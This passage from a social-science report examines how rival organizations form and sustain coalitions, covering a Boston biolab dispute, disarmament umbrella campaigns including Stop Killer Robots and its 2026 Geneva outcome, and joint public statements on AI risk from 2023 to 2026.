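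Beamish and Luebbers interviewed 94 people involved in the dispute, 62 of them active in the coalition. They identified four practices that helped the coalition survive.

- **Agreeing whose cause came first.** The Roxbury activists made it a condition that their grievances would take priority, and the outsiders accepted. The outsiders could keep their own reasons for opposing the laboratory. Important plans needed a vote at a coalition meeting and then the approval of the Roxbury group's leader and inner circle.
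- **Dividing the work.** Roxbury activists knocked on doors, protested and packed public meetings. The outsiders lobbied state legislators, wrote for newspapers and gathered the signatures of 165 scientists and other experts.
- **Removing people who broke the rules.** The coalition expelled the leader of an antiwar group whom Roxbury activists accused of raising money at house parties without telling the other members. The Roxbury group also removed its own co-chair, who had been appearing on television two or three times a week.
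- **Taking on each other's concerns.** Many peace activists came to see racism as a central reason to fight the laboratory. Roxbury activists came to regard it as a military danger that no community should have to accept.

The division of work caused trouble at first. The outsiders drafted a state bill to regulate the laboratory because they thought it might be built whatever they did. Roxbury activists objected that asking for regulation meant accepting the laboratory. After long discussion, the coalition approved a legislative effort, but presented its aim as stopping the laboratory and gave direct action priority. After that, each side could do what it did best without asking the other to approve every step.

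Some outsiders thought the expulsions were unnecessary and had deprived the coalition of talented people, and a few called the Roxbury group authoritarian. But Beamish and Luebbers think the expulsions reassured Roxbury activists that wealthier allies would not take over. Similar expulsions might have split a coalition without an agreed leader.

Beamish and Luebbers chose this case because the coalition had lasted, so it can't show how often these practices fail. The threat also lasted. Opponents of the laboratory still had something to stop in 2009, and two lawsuits had given them some hope. To separate the effect of the practices from the effect of the threat, researchers would need coalitions that handled their differences equally well but whose threat disappeared.

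### What partners need after the first event

A long campaign gives partners more occasions to fall out. Suppose each contested decision has a 5 percent chance of ending a coalition. An event coalition that faces four decisions has an 81 percent chance of surviving them all, while a campaign coalition that faces 40 has a 13 percent chance. The practices in Boston could improve those odds in two ways.

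| Invented campaign coalition | Contested joint decisions | Risk per decision | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special arrangements | 40 | 5% | 13% |
| Members divide the work and decide more things separately | 10 | 5% | 60% |
| Members trust each other more | 40 | 1% | 67% |

These figures leave out the effects that real disputes have on one another. The next dispute can be easier after a fair settlement or harder because of a grudge.

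Members also need to trust the people who act for the coalition. Van Dyke and Amos describe an interfaith coalition that held regular accountability sessions, where grassroots supporters could question its representatives about their intentions. Such sessions can also reveal conflicts between a group and its own supporters. For example, a national organization may want to accept a compromise that its local members oppose, and an agreement among the coalition's leaders will not resolve that conflict.

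A fair division of work doesn't have to be equal. In one coalition of unions and community groups, the community groups left representing workers to the unions. In a comparison of 14 protest events, partners mobilized more people when one organization led the planning and the others concentrated on turnout. Over time, though, the lead organization may tire of planning, or the others may resent its control.

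The cases give conflicting evidence about public disagreement. The Washington coalition let members skip events they disliked, so they could disagree about tactics without leaving. The Boston coalition demanded much more discipline, and its Roxbury members worried that mixed messages about regulation would weaken their case. The Washington approach suits groups with separate reputations to protect, while the Boston approach may work better when a campaign has a single demand and its members agree on who should speak for it.

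### When a coalition should end

A coalition can last without achieving its goals. Beamish and Luebbers follow Staggenborg in counting both longevity and the achievement of goals as success, but the two can conflict. Keeping a coalition going takes staff time that its members could spend on other campaigns, and members tend to compete for donations again once the urgency has passed. The Seattle protesters disrupted the trade talks without creating a permanent organization, and it isn't clear that they needed one.

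It is therefore more useful to ask whether a coalition still had a task when it ended. The antiwar coalition broke up while American troops were still fighting, which probably reduced the movement's influence. In Washington, the coalition lost its immediate task when the World Bank and the IMF canceled their meetings, although the protesters' demands for debt cancellation and open meetings remained.

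The Boston coalition lasted but did not prevent construction of the laboratory, which began in 2006. It helped delay the laboratory's most dangerous work, after the state's highest court and a national research panel found that the project's sponsors had not adequately examined the risks. City health officials approved that work in 2017. Opponents who wanted no laboratory lost, but the coalition's persistence achieved something for those who mainly wanted stricter scrutiny.

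How long a coalition needs to last depends on its goal. Activists can disrupt a summit in a week, but a treaty banning a weapon can take years to negotiate and many more to enforce, so disarmament groups have a strong reason to build lasting coalitions.

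## Umbrella campaigns against landmines, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons

Disarmament groups compete for a small pool of grants and for the attention of the few reporters who cover arms control. Some also compete in other fields. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International appeal to many of the same donors, yet both have campaigned in the same coalition against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

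Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, is an umbrella campaign: a lasting coalition of many organizations that work toward one goal under a common name, with a central staff. Disarmament groups built three earlier umbrella campaigns, against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

| Campaign | Founders and date | Who runs it | Members | Central demand | Result |
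|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) | Six organizations, including Human Rights Watch, Handicap International and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, in 1992 | Steering committee and coordinator | More than 1,000 organizations by 1997 | A ban on antipersonnel mines | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 |
| Cluster Munition Coalition (CMC) | Human rights, aid and disarmament groups, many of them from the landmine campaign, in 2003 | Steering committee, co-chairs and coordinator | About 300 organizations in 2008 | At first a conditional halt, later a ban | Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 |
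| International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) | International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, in 2007 | Steering group of about ten organizations, with staff in Geneva | 468 organizations in late 2017 | A treaty banning nuclear weapons | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 |
| Stop Killer Robots | Human Rights Watch and other groups, in 2013 | Steering committee and executive director | More than 270 organizations in 2025 | A treaty that keeps meaningful human control over the use of force | No treaty yet |

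The first three campaigns won their treaties, but the leading military powers, the United States, Russia and China, have joined none of them. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions convention.

All four coalitions, however, have lasted well beyond a single event. The landmine campaign is more than 30 years old, and Stop Killer Robots has held together for 13 years without a victory.

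### One demand and many campaigns

The founders of the later campaigns largely copied the first one. Members must endorse one short demand. A small steering group decides on international strategy, and a few central staff deal with diplomats and reporters. National campaigns choose their own tactics, so one can lobby a defense ministry while another collects signatures or stages a protest with a cardboard robot.

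A campaign with fewer demands gives its members less to disagree about. Suppose 100 organizations are considering joining a campaign, and each demand in its platform would put off 10 percent of those still interested. A platform with one demand would attract 90 organizations, but a platform with five would attract only 59.

The remaining members can still be very different, as they were in the landmine campaign. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation represented former soldiers, medico international was a left-leaning German aid organization, and Human Rights Watch took no position on whether most wars were justified. They would have struggled to agree on a statement about war in general, but they only needed to agree that antipersonnel mines kept killing civilians long after the fighting stopped.

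Members also keep their own names and can still speak for themselves. At a consultation on autonomous weapons in January 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) endorsed Stop Killer Robots' earlier comments, repeated some of them and added a few of its own. It also describes itself as a co-founder when it mentions the campaign, as Human Rights Watch (2025) did in a call for treaty talks. A donor can therefore see both how broad the coalition is and what one group contributes. The peace groups that lobbied Congress in the 1980s had to find this balance themselves, whereas an umbrella campaign provides for it from the start.

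The last part of the design is close work with friendly governments. The landmine campaign had official observer status at the 1997 Oslo negotiations and lobbied delegates between sessions. Governments that want a treaty gain expertise and publicity from campaigners, who learn which states are wavering. In September 2026, six governments cosponsored a New York forum on autonomous weapons with the UN human rights office, the Red Cross, The Elders (a group of former leaders), and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026) reports that ministers and UN officials used the forum to call for negotiations that November.

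### Disputes over tactics and disputes over the demand

This design makes ideological distance less of an obstacle, since members don't have to settle disagreements that fall outside the demand. The German landmine campaign, for instance, also opposed antivehicle mines. It could say so in Germany without persuading the rest of the ICBL, which campaigned only against antipersonnel mines.

A carefully worded demand can let groups campaign together even when they disagree about the goal. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and some fail to explode until a farmer or a child disturbs them. When the CMC began, not all its members favored a complete ban. Its founding call therefore asked states to stop using, producing and trading cluster munitions until they had resolved the humanitarian problems. Groups that wanted to abolish the weapon could support this, and so could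 groups that thought more reliable fuses might be enough. In 2006 Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon, where many failed to explode, including some with self-destruct devices. This weakened the case for technical fixes, and the coalition went on to campaign for a ban.

ICAN faced a dispute it could not settle this way. It first called for a comprehensive convention in which nuclear-armed states would agree to dismantle their arsenals. In the early 2010s it turned to a simpler ban that other states could adopt without them. Some veteran disarmament advocates still preferred a convention negotiated with the nuclear powers and doubted that a treaty without them would achieve much. National campaigns could not each make their own choice, because diplomats needed to know which treaty ICAN wanted. ICAN kept growing after the change, but the debate continued in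 the wider disarmament movement.

Stop Killer Robots has broadened its demand. Human Rights Watch (2019), a co-founder of the campaign, called a comprehensive prohibition of fully autonomous weapons "the only viable option". By 2025 it described the coalition's aim as a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons systems. The newer wording covers weapons that fall short of full autonomy and is easier for cautious governments to support. But it is harder to turn into a slogan, and campaigners now have to agree on which systems to ban and which to restrict.

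These cases suggest that how far apart partners can be ideologically depends on what they have to decide together. An umbrella campaign can include organizations that differ greatly on war, religion or economics, as long as they agree on one law.

### Governments willing to leave a deadlocked forum

The campaigns against landmines and nuclear weapons each succeeded when a group of governments became willing to negotiate outside a forum in which a few states could block agreement. A worsening threat can't fully explain the timing, because antipersonnel mines had been killing civilians for decades before the ICBL began the five-year campaign that won its treaty, and nuclear weapons had threatened cities since 1945.

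Efforts to ban landmines were blocked in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. In 1996 they agreed only to tighten existing restrictions. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa about a year later to sign a complete ban, and 122 did. In 2006 the CCW's members failed to agree to negotiate a cluster munitions treaty, and Norway started a separate process that produced one in about 15 months.

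The nuclear campaign took longer. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014. The UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, then set up negotiations. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the resulting treaty.

These openings explain the treaties better than they explain why the coalitions formed. The ICBL began four years before Canada's invitation, the CMC more than three years before Norway's process, and ICAN six years before the first humanitarian conference. The founders evidently did not wait for governments to become receptive, though an opening gave many more organizations a reason to join and gave existing members a deadline. This fits the evidence from other movements that openings affect what a coalition can do more than whether it forms.

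The Stop Killer Robots campaign comes close to testing the difference. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), people saw autonomous weapons as a future problem when the campaign began, but by 2025 there were reports of highly autonomous systems in use in Gaza and Ukraine. So the threat has grown, and the campaign has used much the same design as its predecessors, but it has lacked a government willing to do what Canada and Norway did. The comparison isn't perfect, because militaries may value autonomous weapons more than they valued landmines, which would make governments harder to persuade in any forum.

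### The same people and a few funders

The campaigns also shared leaders. Jody Williams, the first coordinator of the ICBL, won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize jointly with the campaign and later helped found Stop Killer Robots. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch worked on the landmine campaign in the 1990s and coordinated Stop Killer Robots in its early years. Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, who had helped lead the CMC, founded the organization Article 36, which then joined the steering groups of both ICAN and Stop Killer Robots.

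People still move between the member organizations. Verity Coyle was a senior adviser to Amnesty International when talks on autonomous weapons failed in 2021 (Fortune, 2021), and by 2026 was deputy director for arms at Human Rights Watch. In such a small field, a director who treats a rival organization badly may soon be negotiating with one of its former employees or applying to it for a job.

The campaigns have become part of a single community. In *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, Fruet (2026) reports that its members spent two months working on autonomous weapons in Geneva, cluster munitions in Laos and a range of arms issues in New York. The landmine and cluster munition campaigns merged their central organizations in 2011.

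ICAN is a partial exception because the physicians who proposed it were not among the ICBL's founders, though they took the ICBL as their model. The design can evidently spread by example as well as through personal ties. Those ties may matter more once a campaign is under way, when its steering group has to decide quickly and members have to trust it.

Much of the money came from a few governments and foundations. Norway supported all three of the earlier campaigns. George Soros's foundation, the Open Society Institute, helped pay for landmine work, and a memorial fund for Princess Diana supported the campaign against cluster munitions. This funding fits Zald and McCarthy's hypothesis that grants to coalitions encourage cooperation. When a foundation pays for a joint secretariat, the coalition's members have little reason to compete with each other for that grant.

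Relying on so few funders is risky, however, because a campaign that depends on one government for both money and diplomatic support can lose both after an election. Norway cut its support for ICAN after a more conservative government took office, and it did not take part in the negotiations on the nuclear ban.

### Which weapons the leading groups take up

Activists have tried to start campaigns against many other weapons. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011) and the book *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter studied why only some of these campaigns won the support of leading organizations. Carpenter surveyed, interviewed and held focus groups with people who work in humanitarian and human rights organizations.

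Carpenter argues that a few well-connected organizations act as gatekeepers. When Human Rights Watch or the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adopts an issue, smaller groups, donors and diplomats take it seriously. If these gatekeepers decline an issue, it can remain obscure however hard its supporters work. Carpenter shows that a central organization can prevent a coalition from growing by doing nothing, whereas most network research treats a central position as useful for connecting others.

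The number of victims does not explain the gatekeepers' choices well. Opponents of depleted uranium, a dense metal used in armor-piercing shells, formed an international coalition in 2003, citing illness among soldiers and civilians. They never won the backing that the landmine campaign had, partly because scientists disagreed about the health effects. Blinding laser weapons had hardly any victims and no army had used them widely, but the ICRC and Human Rights Watch opposed them, and the CCW's members banned them in 1995.

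According to Carpenter, staff at leading organizations also consider who is proposing an issue, which other groups already work on it and whether it would interfere with their existing campaigns. A group may avoid an issue because it seems to belong to another organization, or because it worries that an eccentric cause will damage its reputation for serious work. These are largely judgments about other organizations, so rivalry can affect which coalitions form even when nobody openly opposes them.

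Autonomous weapons went from being a neglected issue to being the subject of a campaign. In 2009 a few academics, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. For about three years the leading organizations showed little interest in the danger, which many people associated with science fiction. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013.

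The academics' arguments and the weapons had not changed enough in those months to explain the difference, but Human Rights Watch's decision gave other groups some assurance that the campaign would be large and respectable. Lobbyists behave similarly when they join coalitions with an organization they consider pivotal. However, the academics' earlier work may have persuaded Human Rights Watch, so its decision may not have been the only cause.

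### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and Stop Killer Robots has repeatedly threatened to take the issue to another forum. Human Rights Watch (2019) warned delegates that willing states would "move down another path" together with the campaign. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) set out other ways to negotiate a treaty after almost ten years of talks without results. After another unproductive session, Stop Killer Robots looked to the General Assembly, where a small minority could not block progress.

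Campaigners nevertheless kept working within the CCW, where support was growing. Automated Decision Research, the campaign's research team, reports in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) that 42 countries declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate from a draft list of elements, and that more than 70 supported this a year later. According to a UN transcript (2026), the group of governmental experts that had worked on the elements for three years adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026.

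Before the CCW's review conference that November, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to agree on a mandate to negotiate a new protocol to the convention. On the opening day, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also called for a binding instrument, as Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026) reported. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that a large majority of the convention's 128 members supported one.

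The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, November 21. The members agreed to develop an international instrument over the next two years but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. A Japanese news report on the final document, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), compares the decision with what different states had asked for.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
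|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A nonbinding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Mexico and five other states | A new binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Decision | A document whose legal status remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The experts will now write the instrument itself, whereas their previous mandate covered only its elements. They will also recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. But their report requires consensus, so any member that opposes binding rules can block the recommendation.

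The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, hailed the decision as a significant achievement, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", and delegates settled on "elaborate". The campaign called the result a "watered-down mandate" without a clear path to a binding treaty, in a statement quoted by The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delay put civilians at risk. In the same report, Coyle called the outcome disappointing on behalf of Human Rights Watch, so the campaign and its member organization gave the press the same message. ICRC (2026) also regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

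Both assessments are reasonable. States have moved from listing elements to drafting rules, which is further than they got in 2021, when an American delegate praised an open-ended outcome as "a dream mandate". But the main disagreement remains. In October, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the five opponents. Four of the five belong to the CCW, and any one of them can still block a treaty there.

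The vote shows that many states might join a process outside the CCW, although a state can support negotiations in the CCW without being willing to abandon it. Some observers and former military officials already favor considering an outside process. The campaign will then have to choose between a weaker agreement that includes the major military powers and a stronger one that probably leaves them out, which could divide its members. ICAN's experience suggests that the members cannot leave this choice to each national campaign.

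### The campaigns people don't remember

Two of these campaigns won the Nobel Peace Prize, which is one reason people study them. If many forgotten campaigns had the same design, their success would be weak evidence of how well it works. Carpenter's research gives another reason for caution, because leading organizations choose their issues partly by how promising they look. An umbrella campaign with famous members may therefore have started with better odds than others.

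The coalition against depleted uranium had a common name and a single demand but did not win a treaty. A network against the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities, which began in 2011, obtained a political declaration in 2022 but no binding ban. Stop Killer Robots has not won a treaty yet either, despite its size and experienced leaders. These cases make it unlikely that a common name and a single demand are enough to produce a treaty.

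The selection problem is different for the question of whether rivals can cooperate. All four campaigns, and the one against depleted uranium, formed and lasted whether or not they won, so the missing evidence is attempts that never became coalitions. Researchers could start with the ten issues listed on the website that published Fruet's review, which include incendiary weapons, armed drones and law enforcement equipment. They could trace who tried to organize on each issue and which groups declined to join. The list has no separate entry for depleted uranium, and researchers would have to look further for issues that gatekeepers rejected entirely.

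Long membership lists are also weak evidence of close cooperation, since some members may be tag-alongs, as in Washington coalitions. The evidence is better for the organizations on the steering group, which commit staff and share decisions for years. But these organizations also have the longest history of working together, so their example may not apply to rivals who are only now getting to know each other.

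## Joint statements on AI since 2023

The steering groups of the disarmament campaigns commit staff for years. Groups worried about AI have mostly asked each other only to sign joint statements. Such a statement is an event coalition, and often a weak one, because a signatory can agree with a paragraph and do nothing more. It still shows which groups are willing to appear together in public.

Two American nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), organized most of the best-known statements. FLI also took part in the autonomous weapons campaign. CAIS works to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

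### A pause letter that divided AI's critics

In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (2023) published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It proposed that labs and outside experts use the time to develop shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs refused.

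Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people signed the letter within days, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The number of signatures later passed 30,000. Pranksters added some false names, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had to deny that he had signed, adding that he disagreed with the letter's premise. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called a moratorium "a terrible idea". A spokesperson for the AI company Anthropic welcomed the debate without endorsing the pause.

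The reply that mattered most for later coalitions came from other critics of the AI industry. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which the letter cited. They objected that FLI focused on imaginary future minds and neglected what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. They also thought the letter's talk of powerful "digital minds" advertised the companies' products. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for AI-generated media, and disagreed with FLI mainly about what the problem was.

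No leading lab announced a pause. Musk, who had signed the letter calling for one, launched a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023, so signing did not reliably predict what even a famous signatory would do next.

### A sentence that rival companies could sign

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no policy proposal, deadline or instruction to anyone.

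Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who lead competing companies, signed the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google. Meta's leaders did not. LeCun argued that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. According to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, CAIS confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. This helped it avoid the false names that had embarrassed FLI.

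CAIS wanted to make it easier for experts to voice severe concerns and see how many others shared them. A short text with no demands suited this purpose, but it also meant that Altman's signature did not oblige OpenAI to do anything.

### Red lines and superintelligence

In September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, the French Center for AI Safety and two partner organizations published a call for "red lines", limits that AI should never cross. More than 200 people signed, including ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The signatories wanted governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026.

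The call set a deadline but left governments to choose the limits. The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* gave two examples, bans on AI that impersonates people and on AI that copies itself. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* noted that the signatories suggested routes to a treaty but did not demand concrete next steps. That week Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI.

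More than 70 organizations also signed, many of them dedicated to AI safety. Others work in different fields, such as Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group that announced its participation in *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’*.

FLI's next statement, in October 2025, called only for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could outthink humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely. People Matters reported more than 800 signatories by the first evening, and The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* soon reported over 1,000.

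The 2025 signatories covered a far wider political range than those of 2023. CyberScoop listed Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. SiliconANGLE (2025) also listed half a dozen former members of Congress, three members of the European Parliament, Prince Harry and Meghan Markle. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the CAIS statement, did not sign this one.

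Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI until that summer, objected that such statements are too vague to turn into policy. The text does not explain who would judge whether scientists agreed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, argued that it only required adequate safety measures and was not a ban in the usual sense. Both descriptions help explain why so many different people could sign, including those who wanted superintelligence never to exist and those who wanted it in ten years with better safeguards.

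### Ninety people in a New Orleans hotel

FLI's next text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, had much more content. FLI drafted it in several in-person workshops, then gathered its partners in New Orleans to ratify it. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) dates the meeting to January 26–28, and FLI released the text on March 4.

About 90 people attended the meeting, and none knew who else had accepted until they walked into the room. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives, and veterans of Bernie Sanders's presidential campaigns next to Trump supporters. The participants who spoke to Nguyen said that Max Tegmark, an FLI co-founder, had invited them. Tegmark acted as a broker and had spent months talking to Randi Weingarten, the president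 of the American Federation of Teachers. Weingarten could not attend but helped with the drafting, and discovered that the union and FLI had been working on similar ideas "without knowing it".

FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of FLI told Nguyen that corporate views tend to dominate such events because companies are so large and well funded. FLI had invited people from the industry to its 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the 23 principles that came out of it.

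The result was 33 principles under five themes.

| Theme | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Off-switches for powerful systems; no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no government bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | No exploiting children's emotional attachment; labels on AI-generated content |
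| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; control over personal data |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Legal liability for defects; criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases |

Only a few of these concern human extinction or loss of control. Most deal with children, jobs, privacy and corporate power, the kind of existing harm that Gebru and colleagues had accused FLI of neglecting. The signatories include Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, and the consumer group Public Citizen.

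FLI's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), listed organizations separately from individuals. They included the teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. PauseAI and ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, also backed the declaration. More than 40 organizations supported it at launch, according to the NBC News report *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*. The declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), later listed 313 organizations and 908 individuals.

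### What signatories of the declaration agreed to

Nguyen reported that every principle in the declaration won the approval of at least 94 percent of the attendees in New Orleans. That is impressive for such a mixed group, but FLI chose whom to invite, and the figure leaves out any proposals the drafters dropped.

High support for each principle doesn't mean everyone accepted all of them. Suppose, as a worst case, that 6 percent of attendees had rejected each principle and that objections to different principles were unrelated. Only 13 percent would then have accepted all 33. The true share was surely higher, but FLI did not need to find out, because the signatories only "agree with the spirit" of the principles.

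The AFL-CIO Tech Institute used this latitude to publish a supplemental statement. It supported the declaration's spirit and five themes but added eight policies, starting with stronger labor rights. The institute also warned against conceding that the adoption of AI is inevitable. FLI initially told reporters that the AFL-CIO itself had signed, and had to correct this. The difference matters because the AFL-CIO represents millions of union members, while the institute is a separate body that works on technology.

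FLI's form asks individuals for a role and an organization to display next to their names, so a reader may mistake an employee's opinion for the employer's policy. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, for example, is among the declaration's most prominent signatories. In November 2025 he had announced a team at Microsoft to build superintelligence, which he promised to keep under human control. He may see no contradiction, but we cannot infer from his signature whether Microsoft would accept a prohibition.

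An organization's signature usually means more than an individual's, since its leaders have to answer to a board or to members. When the teachers' union signs, a teacher who dislikes Bannon can complain. Weingarten thought the risk worthwhile because lawmakers could ignore one union more easily than several unions, churches and conservatives together. But the declaration didn't require organizations to contribute money or staff. FLI paid for the related advertising campaign, which had a budget of up to $8 million.

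People from the left and right found it harder to share an organization than to sign a joint statement. In March 2026 the new group Humans First held a meeting in a New York church hall. Its organizers included a veteran of the climate group Sunrise Movement, and a former correspondent for Bannon's show represented the Trump movement. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that a month later Humans First rebranded itself as a group of "grassroots conservatives". It had also been attacked from the right by David Sacks, a leading White House adviser on AI, who called it "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

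### September 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI's critics had to decide how to respond to an unexpected ally, the AI industry. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives, had signed "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if it became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but did not ask for an immediate pause (Le360, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*). On September 12, Amodei called for companies to coordinate a slowdown, and Altman and Musk publicly supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026).

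Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for its campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, responded two days later. Its director, Evan Greer, accepted in the group's *Statement* (2026) that the technology is dangerous but refused to trust "these self-interested billionaires" to write the rules. Greer wanted Congress to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to avoid laws that would weaken open-source models or entrench the largest companies. Greer also called unregulated AI a threat to human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself".

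This is closer to FLI's position than the ethics researchers' 2023 reply was, but it comes from different people, so it doesn't show that those researchers changed their minds. Groups on this side of the debate also have their own partners. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, published a joint statement that lists Fight for the Future and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded.

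On September 15 FLI held an all-day "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) described it as an attempt to persuade Congress to act faster. The day before, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the announced speakers included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic over safety fears; Weingarten; the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn; the archbishop of San Francisco; and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot.

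Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. Both attacked the power of the technology industry and demanded stricter controls, but they disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party and cut off its supply of American chips. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) concluded that the speakers largely agreed on the need for safeguards but not on what these should be.

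The two men fit Whittier's description of collaborative adversaries, although they were much more open about their collaboration than the feminist and conservative opponents of pornography had been. Sharing a stage was also easy to accept, because neither man had to endorse the other's speech. The next day, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI (Stan 2026, *Hit the brakes*), although she may have intended to do so anyway.

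Two weeks later, on September 29, civil society groups issued the most demanding of the joint statements, a call for a global moratorium. It was signed by more than 60 organizations and experts (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) attributes the statement to members of IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, and to other organizations and individuals, rather than to a single convener. The signatories work on digital rights, labor, racial and gender justice, education and the environment, among other subjects.

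The signatories called for an immediate worldwide halt to the development, deployment and sale of "frontier AI". They defined this as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. They told governments to impose the halt and start negotiating a binding agreement, companies to cooperate with regulators, and investors to stop financing such models. The halt would last until five conditions were met:

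- independent testing and certification before release, including ways to contain and shut down a model
- disclosure of safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests
- a legal duty to prevent human rights and environmental harm, backed by civil and criminal liability
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it
- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance

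In 2023, prominent ethics researchers criticized a proposed six-month pause on AI training. Human rights groups later wanted a longer and broader pause, for reasons that included possible extinction as well as existing fraud, surveillance and job losses. Like Fight for the Future before them, they treated the companies' calls for a slowdown as an admission rather than a solution.

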